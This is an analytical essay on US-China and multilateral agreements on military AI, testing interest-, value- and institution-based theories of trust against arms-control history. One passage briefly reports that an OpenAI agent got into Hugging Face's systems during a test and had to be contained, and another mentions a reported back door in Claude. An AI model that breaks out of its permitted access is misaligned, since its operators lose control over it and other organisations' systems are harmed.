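The joint declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Putin the same day covered United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, but not AI, according to EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the wider Asia-Pacific meeting to oppose global rules that might constrain the technology. This is consistent with a private understanding with Xi, but it makes a detailed written one less likely. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in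 mid-December.

### Chip controls and accusations of theft

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent defended the controls in the same interview in which he announced the understanding. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

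Bessent thinks the two countries can compete over technology and still agree that a person must take part in any major operation. He is right in principle, since the Soviet Union and the United States kept building missiles while observing limits on them. But Beijing views the chip controls differently and has objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. Chen told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. The United States would want to keep its best chips from a military rival whether it sought security or was greedy, so the controls should not much change a careful observer's estimate of American aims. They probably do more harm with officials who already expect the worst.

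The controls may also make future agreements harder to verify, because counting chips is easiest when a few known companies make all of them. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence but had ordered very few because it was trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If China does build its own supply, inspectors would have to trace chips through factories that Beijing controls.

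On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, also accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The method, called distillation, involves training a model on the output of a better one. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. China called the accusation "groundless", and no neutral body exists to settle the matter.

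This dispute affects the dialogue because Bessent wants the two sides to share ways of testing models, and detailed test results show what a model can do and where it fails. American companies that believe their competitors are already copying their models have little reason to hand over more. Even people who want AI development to slow down share some of this distrust. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a safety slowdown in an essay on 12 September. According to Lim and Kok, he also warned in the essay that America and other countries would be in serious danger if China took the lead.

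China already suspects that safety tests based on American models serve American companies, so it could suspect the same of US advice on testing.

### Declarations by larger groups

In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, most of them American allies and partners. China and Russia had not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

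The value-based view explains this membership fairly well, since most of the states that joined already trusted the United States. It also explains why the declaration does little for relations between rivals. Under the declaration, a state's military AI should be open to audit, but only by that state's own defence personnel. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States dropped this from the revised version of November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi affirmed much the same thing.

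A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague the same month and at first included China too.

| Summit | States that endorsed the final document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

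The hosts did not invite Russia to the first two summits. The documents became somewhat more specific over time, which may have led fewer states to sign. The first was a short call to action, and the second included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Under the A Coruña document, states were to share information about how they oversee military AI where this was consistent with national security, which lets each government decide how much to reveal. Delegates also told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign.

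Participants became less willing to commit themselves over three summits in three years, whereas on the institutional view repeated meetings should have made them more willing. Values do not explain the American reversal either, because the United States was still one democracy among others when it declined to sign in 2026. Its government had changed, and with it the official view of what the country gains from such declarations.

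Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for 13 years, under a convention on conventional weapons that includes all the main military powers and works by consensus. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin developing international rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and the governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

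A text that the United States, Russia and China all accept would mean more than one that only their critics sign. But requiring consensus lets any of them delay the text, as Russia has done in the talks on biological weapons, and each can support drafting because it can still reject the result.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promoted by President Macron of France, concerns the companies that build advanced models more than armed forces. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not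 sign. Since companies are likely to notice many incidents first, their promise to share alerts could still provide part of what the American-Chinese channel lacks.

### What another state could check

The Political Declaration, the REAIM documents and the agreements between the United States and China contain no provisions for verification. The Paris Call comes closest, but its signers decide when outside testing is appropriate, and the testing applies to companies' models, not weapons.

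| Step | Source of trust it mainly draws on | What another state could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Institutions | Whether officials meet again |
| Nuclear statement, 2024 | Interests | Almost nothing about the command system |
| US-China AI dialogue, 2026 | Institutions | Whether meetings happen and who attends |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Interests | Whether an alert came before an incident became public |
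| Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Interests | Nothing, until the two sides agree on what it means |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Values | Published policies and legal reviews |
| REAIM documents, 2023–26 | Values and institutions | Published policies |
| UN drafting of rules, 2026 | Institutions | Nothing yet, as the rules do not exist |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Interests and institutions | Results of outside tests, if signers publish them |

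The classification is rough. For example, the incident channel rests on a shared fear of accidents, but it would become an institution once officials began to staff it.

### First steps or cheap talk

Supporters of these agreements can point out that the subject has widened. The 2024 statement covered nuclear weapons, but two years later American officials were describing a rule for all major military operations, and the two governments had agreed on a new channel. Nuclear verification also began with weak arrangements, and negotiators can hardly write inspection rules for a promise they have not yet agreed on. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

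Sceptics can point out that no government has retired a system, opened a site or delayed a programme because of these agreements. In September, after agreeing to the alert channel, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A greedy state could have taken all these steps without losing anything, so in Kydd's terms they reveal little about either government.

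The sceptics have been more convincing so far, but their argument applies to some steps more than others. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, so the 2024 statement is fairly credible even though it required neither to give anything up. The Shenzhen understanding is most credible where it repeats that statement and least credible on conventional warfare, where an army might gain by leaving its officers out of the decision.

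The incident channel could become informative with use. Suppose that a security-seeking state would report eight in ten of the embarrassing accidents it could have hidden, and a greedy state five in ten. A government that initially put the probability that its rival was security-seeking at 0.2 should raise it to about 0.51 after learning that the rival had reported all three such accidents. If it then discovered a fourth that the rival had concealed, it should lower the probability to about 0.29. It would learn nothing from alerts about accidents already in the newspapers, since either type of state would send them. A state that is honest about accidents may still plan to break a promise about weapons, so these figures are an upper bound on what the channel could reveal about military aims.

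Even that would require the governments to agree on what to report and to name the people who will answer. Publishing a Chinese text of the Shenzhen rule would also take little effort. Steps this easy would not prove good faith, but if neither government has taken them after several more meetings, it will be hard to keep calling the 2026 agreements a beginning.

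## Where the three sources explain outcomes poorly

The AI agreements since 2023 draw on different sources of trust, but no agreement lets one state check another's military AI. If the sources explained how much checking states accept, agreements with stronger shared interests, values or institutions should also have stronger checks. Seven agreements allow a rough test. A question mark means another reader could reasonably choose a different rating.

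| Agreement | Shared interest | Shared values | Institutions and channels | Ease of checking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Strong | Weak? | Partial? | High | Inspectors admitted, missiles destroyed; treaty ended in 2019 |
| New START, 2011 | Strong | Weak | Strong | High | Inspections until 2020; both sides stayed at or near the limits |
| Biological convention, 1972 | Partial? | Strong? | Weak | Low | No inspectors; huge secret Soviet programme |
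| Chemical convention, 1993 | Strong | Strong? | Strong? | High? | Inspectors admitted, declared stockpiles destroyed; some cheating |
| ABACC, 1991 | Strong | Partial? | Strong? | High | Argentina and Brazil inspect each other |
| Cyber pledge, 2015 | Partial | Weak | Weak | Low? | No inspectors; disputed lull, then accusations |
| US-China AI steps, 2024–26 | Partial? | Weak | Weak | Low | Statements and a planned channel; no inspectors |

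Moscow wanted the Pershing missiles gone, the New START limits suited both countries' plans, chemical stockpiles were ageing, and Argentina and Brazil needed trade more than an arms race. China made the cyber pledge largely to avoid sanctions, so its interest was weaker. Interest in the biological convention is harder to rate, because Washington had little use for the weapons but Moscow wanted them. Interest in the AI steps is also harder to rate, because both governments fear an accidental nuclear launch but either might gain from faster conventional targeting.

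The United States shares few political values with Russia or China, although Gorbachev's reforms were narrowing the gap when he signed the INF Treaty. Almost every government condemns biological and chemical weapons, but signing a ban does not show that a government intends to comply. Argentina and Brazil began to reconcile under military rule, before they became democracies.

The parties to New START constantly exchanged notifications. The biological convention has a tiny staff, the cyber talks soon lapsed, and nobody has said who will answer the AI incident channel. The INF negotiators could build on earlier arms talks but had little experience of inspections. The chemical convention and ABACC have strong agencies, but the agreements created those agencies, so they cannot explain why the states agreed.

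Missiles, covered warheads and nuclear plants are fairly easy to inspect, while germs and targeting software are not. Chemical weapons inspectors can count stockpiles but may miss small quantities. After the cyber pledge, security firms could count break-ins but had to guess the hackers' purpose.

States admitted inspectors under four of the seven agreements, and the same four are rated strong on shared interests and high on ease of checking. The ratings for institutions match this pattern almost as well. Because the ratings for shared interests, ease of checking and institutions vary together, the table cannot show which of them mattered. The ratings for shared values match the pattern worst, with clear mismatches for New START and the biological convention.

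Even identifying the outcome takes judgement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a one-page news item, reported the new AI dialogue and incident channel as agreed points from the same visit.

*跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, 2025), a Chinese article on the "trap" of comparing AI with nuclear technology, argues that such comparisons overlook how differently the two technologies work, and that Cold War thinking leaves out everyone except the two main rivals. This is another reason for caution about the table, since three of its seven rows are nuclear and every party in it is a government.

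### One act, several explanations

The AI incident channel fits all three views of trust. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports Bessent's argument from shared interests, that the United States and China will keep competing on AI but must work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings. Kelly and colleagues' call for a "habit of talking" supports the institutional view. Someone looking for shared values could cite both governments' statements that humans must stay in control of AI. A historian choosing between these explanations would need to know whether the two governments would have agreed on the channel without the fear of accidents, the earlier contacts or the shared language on human control.

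In the closing chapter of *Trust in International Relations*, the political scientist Tuomas Forsberg argues that rational, social and psychological accounts of trust mostly complement each other and may matter at different stages. This approach is sensible for writing history, but it makes a failed explanation hard to recognise, because the historian can choose whichever account seems strongest at each stage.

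Trust is also hard to observe. Forsberg notes that leaders may talk about trust most when they are unsure of it, since people who take it for granted have no need to mention it. Ng reports that in Shenzhen, Trump praised a "very special relationship" with Xi while their governments were still in dispute over AI chips and export controls. Cooperation is also an unreliable sign of trust, since states may cooperate because they have no choice, and states that trust each other may have nothing to cooperate on. Li measured trust directly, but by asking citizens rather than officials.

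Aaron Hoffman has suggested treating an absence of oversight as a sign of trust, while Keating and Ruzicka suggest an absence of hedging, meaning precautions against betrayal. Forsberg thinks these are better signs of trust than cooperation is, though still not proof. Hoffman's measure gives strange results for arms control. It would count the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, as evidence of trust, and ABACC, which has them, as evidence of distrust.

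### When cooperation produces the trust

Han describes trust between states and the governance of AI security as "a continuous and positive interaction process". The interaction can also be negative. Ye Hailin's 2024 article on how international trust is lost and rebuilt, *泛安全化背景下的国际信任缺失与重构*, examines "pan-securitisation", in which governments treat more and more ordinary matters, from chips to student exchanges, as threats to national security. Other states then feel less safe and trust those governments less, so they cooperate less, protect themselves more, and come to see still more matters as threats.

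Ye follows Beijing's official line and blames mainly the United States and its allies, but the mechanism works whichever side starts it. Xiao lists recent examples from both sides. Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters. A Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a back door in Anthropic's AI model Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model.

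A loop like this can mislead anyone who compares trust with cooperation at a single date. Suppose that 30 of 100 pairs of rivals trust each other at the start. Fifty pairs, including 15 of those 30, then sign agreements only because their interests match. After some years of compliance, the share of pairs that trust each other has risen from 30 to 70 per cent among the signers and stayed at 30 per cent among the others. A researcher who compares the two groups only at that point may conclude that trust led the signers to sign, although it had no effect on who did.

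Evidence from before an agreement can correct this mistake. Argentina told Brazil about its secret enrichment plant almost eight years before the two countries created ABACC, so some trust came before the inspections. No comparable evidence about the AI incident channel is public.

Cooperation also does not always produce much trust. In the same book as Forsberg's chapter, Scott Edwards finds that calculations of interest best explain the creation of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. Those calculations helped start cooperation and keep the peace, but the members, most of them not democracies, have not developed the deeper trust of a security community.

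### Explanations chosen after the event

The United States and India were both democracies during the Cold War and still distrusted each other. Carina van de Wetering, another contributor to the book, argues that people construct the meaning of "democracy" through language and practice, so a shared form of government does not produce trust by itself. Finland and Sweden are close neighbours with similar values, but Finland is still suspicious of Sweden in defence cooperation. Tapio Juntunen and Matti Pesu trace this partly to 1990, when Sweden's decision to seek European Community membership surprised Finland.

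Both explanations may be right. But if the states in each pair had trusted each other completely, shared democracy would have seemed an obvious reason. An account that can explain trust and distrust between democracies equally well after the event does little to help a negotiator predict which will occur.

The comparative table leaves similar freedom, since 11 of its 28 ratings are doubtful. If someone set every rating to high or low by tossing a coin, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that at least one of the four columns matched the record on inspectors in all seven cases. Being able to change the doubtful ratings after seeing the outcomes would raise that chance to about 23 per cent. Real ratings rest on evidence, but anyone who already knows how an agreement ended can adjust the doubtful ones to fit without noticing.

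### States as divided actors

A state's promise about AI depends on people who may not agree. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies, universities and specialist safety groups hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI, but governments hold the authority to manage a crisis. Xiao also reports that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain an OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Whoever chose that model relied on Chinese software in an emergency, in the same year that American officials were considering extra security reviews of Chinese models.

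Departments of the same government can also pursue conflicting policies. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls while the Treasury secretary announced an understanding with Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think changing politics in Washington, the chip controls and an unfinished tariff deal threaten the improved relationship. Public opinion can also undo what leaders agree. Ville Sinkkonen's study of the United States and Egypt, also in *Trust in International Relations*, finds that fairly high trust between elites could not sustain the relationship when the wider public was distrustful.

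If a promise of human control depends on a president, the armed forces and the company that maintains the software, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping it, the promise has a 73 per cent chance of surviving. If there is also a one-in-three chance that the next government will abandon it, that falls to about 49 per cent. In Kydd's one-round game, a peaceful rival should cooperate at 73 per cent and refuse at 49 per cent. The rival has no reason to doubt the president's sincerity, and more meetings between the two leaders would not help.

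### Trust in one field and suspicion in another

Trust also varies by subject. Forsberg suggests that European members of NATO may have trusted the United States on security but not on environmental policy. The September summit between Washington and Beijing shows similar variation between rivals. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu 2026) reports that they extended their trade truce by only two months. Most of their planned tariff cuts covered goods such as farm products and holiday decorations, while American concerns about supplies of Chinese rare earths remained. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. A single rating of trust between them would be wrong for some of these subjects.

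Rating each subject separately would be more accurate, but the subjects affect each other. Ye cites research on US-European relations suggesting that a breach of trust in one area can raise doubts in others. With three sources of trust, several subjects and spillovers between subjects, a scholar could probably explain any outcome in seven agreements.

### What other explanations add

The trade-off between transparency and security helps explain why states allow inspection of some weapons and not others, but it is less useful for explaining when they allow it. Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants in 1991, though the plants were hardly easier to inspect than they had been ten years earlier.

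Shifts in power may explain some of the timing. Ye argues that when the balance of power shifts, states become less certain of their future and try to make themselves as secure as possible. The combined share of world output produced by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa rose from about 17 per cent in 2008 to 26 per cent in 2022, while that of the United States, the European Union and Japan fell from about 54 to 45 per cent. Ye adds that slow growth makes states fight harder over what already exists, because one side's gain is then more often the other's loss.

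This account explains the long decline in trust between the United States and China better than it explains the events of 2026. The two governments went from no official talks on AI to an agreed incident channel in a few months, while the balance of power barely changed. A shift in power can also help arms control. The Soviet Union accepted larger cuts than the United States under the INF Treaty when the Soviet economy was in trouble.

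Domestic politics can change faster than interests, values and institutions, which explains some reversals that those three sources do not. New civilian presidents in Argentina and Brazil opened their enrichment plants to each other, and a new American government declined to sign the kind of declaration on military AI that its predecessor had supported. But negotiators would find this explanation hard to use in advance, because they would have to predict who will govern the other country and what those leaders will want.

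### Qi Haotian's theory of risk

In *超越二元论* ("Beyond Dualism"), Qi Haotian (2025), an associate professor at Peking University, sorts relationships over AI by the level of risk and how recognisable the risk is. The level of risk is how much harm an AI system could do, and recognisability is how likely people are to identify the risk. Tests and audits can find many coding errors and data leaks early, but they are much worse at finding harm that appears slowly or only when several systems interact.

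| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Joint control: rivals cooperate to prevent disaster (AI and nuclear weapons) | Joint development (AI in factories) |
| Hard to recognise | Race and confrontation (autonomous weapons, AI in military command) | Cautious separation (AI's use of electricity) |

Governments may also disagree about how serious a risk is. Qi expects one side to want cooperation more than the other if the risk is easy to recognise. For example, the European Union considered companies' handling of personal data more dangerous than the United States did. The EU's top court struck down their data-sharing arrangement in 2020, and a replacement followed in 2023, after the United States strengthened its protections. Qi expects more friction if the risk is hard to recognise. For instance, the United States stresses keeping autonomous weapons under control, while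 Russia stresses the advantage they could bring.

Qi's theory can explain why the same two governments agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024 while competing over most other military AI. Neither their values nor their forms of government changed from one subject to the other. The theory also predicts that rivals would shift from racing to joint control if better testing made the dangers of AI in military command easier to recognise.

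Qi chose each case as a typical example of its type, so the cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Some of the ratings also seem to fit the outcomes too conveniently. An AI error in a nuclear warning system may be as hard to foresee as one in a battlefield command system, but Qi rates the first danger as easy to recognise and the second as hard, which matches how states behaved. Qi acknowledges that risk alone cannot explain the relationship. A supporter of the interest-based view could add that avoiding a serious danger both sides recognise is simply a shared interest.

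A state may also recognise a danger without being able to check what a rival does about it. Qi's theory and ease of checking together explain the AI record better than either does alone. Rivals make promises where the danger is obvious, but because AI systems are so hard to inspect, they have not agreed to verify those promises. The biological convention fits this pattern too. But Qi developed the theory for AI, and two matching cases are weak evidence for extending it beyond AI.

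### The typology as a diagnosis

Han's article is mainly a programme for building trust, so it may be fairer to judge the three categories as a list of what an agreement needs. Such a list can be useful even if it does not predict outcomes. Negotiators whose talks have stalled could use it to ask whether the other side would gain by complying, whether both sides mean the same thing by the rule, and whether either has a reliable way to raise a complaint.

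The understanding that AsiaOne attributes to Trump and Xi has gaps in all three sources of trust. The two sides' interests match better on nuclear launches than on conventional strikes. They have not published a shared definition of "involved", and neither has said where it would take an accusation of cheating. Negotiators could narrow the rule to cases where the two sides' interests match, define "involved" and appoint people to hear complaints.

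Some of Xiao's proposals fill gaps of this kind, although Xiao does not use Han's categories. The two governments could name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, agree on which infrastructure to protect, and draw up a voluntary list of unacceptable cyber activities. Xiao recommends avoiding new sanctions just before a meeting. This restraint might keep the talks going, but it would not show that either side meant to keep a promise.

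Officials can still misjudge which source of trust is missing. American officials kept negotiating telephone links with China as if the two countries lacked channels, when Beijing often saw no benefit in answering. The three categories also do not cover whether states can check compliance in a way they would accept. Negotiators on the biological convention could have satisfied all three and still had no acceptable way to inspect a pharmaceutical plant. The checklist therefore needs a fourth question, about what inspectors would have to see.

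### Observations that would separate the accounts

Some future events would fit one explanation much better than another.

| Observation | Explanation it would support | Explanation it would weaken |
|---|---|---|
| China or the United States lets the other inspect a sensitive AI site while their political systems stay as different as they are now | Interests | Shared values |
| Two allied democracies insist on inspecting each other's military AI | Interests | Shared values |
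| Officials answer the incident channel promptly in a quarrel that neither side expects to lead to war | Institutions | Interests alone |
| States accept checks they had long refused soon after engineers find a way to reveal less, with the same leaders and interests as before | The transparency-security trade-off | All three sources of trust |
| A new government drops an agreement although power, interests and channels are much the same | Domestic politics | Institutions |
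| Tests reveal a danger in military AI that rivals had overlooked, and they move from racing to joint control | Qi's theory | Shifts in power |

The INF Treaty nearly fits the first observation, but Gorbachev was already changing the Soviet political system. A clearer case would be a rival that accepted intrusive checks without political reform. The checks would also have to expose something the rival valued, because any theory could explain why a state would admit inspectors to a site with nothing valuable in it.

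If ideological rivals accepted intrusive checks on AI, that would be stronger evidence for the interest-based view than a refusal would be for the value-based view. Suppose the chance that two such rivals accept within ten years is 30 per cent if the interest-based view is right and 5 per cent if the value-based view is right. Someone who starts out evenly divided between the two views should put about 86 per cent on the interest-based view if the rivals accept, but only about 58 per cent on the value-based view if they refuse, because refusal was likely under both. Decades without inspections between ideological rivals would therefore be weak evidence that shared values are necessary.

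Forsberg notes that accounts of trust also disagree on whether control makes trust more or less likely. Researchers could study this before rivals agree to any inspections by comparing how confident officials are in the other side during joint exercises where each side can check the other and during exercises where neither can. They would have to ask the officials separately whether they believed the other side was complying and whether they expected it to comply once the checks ended.
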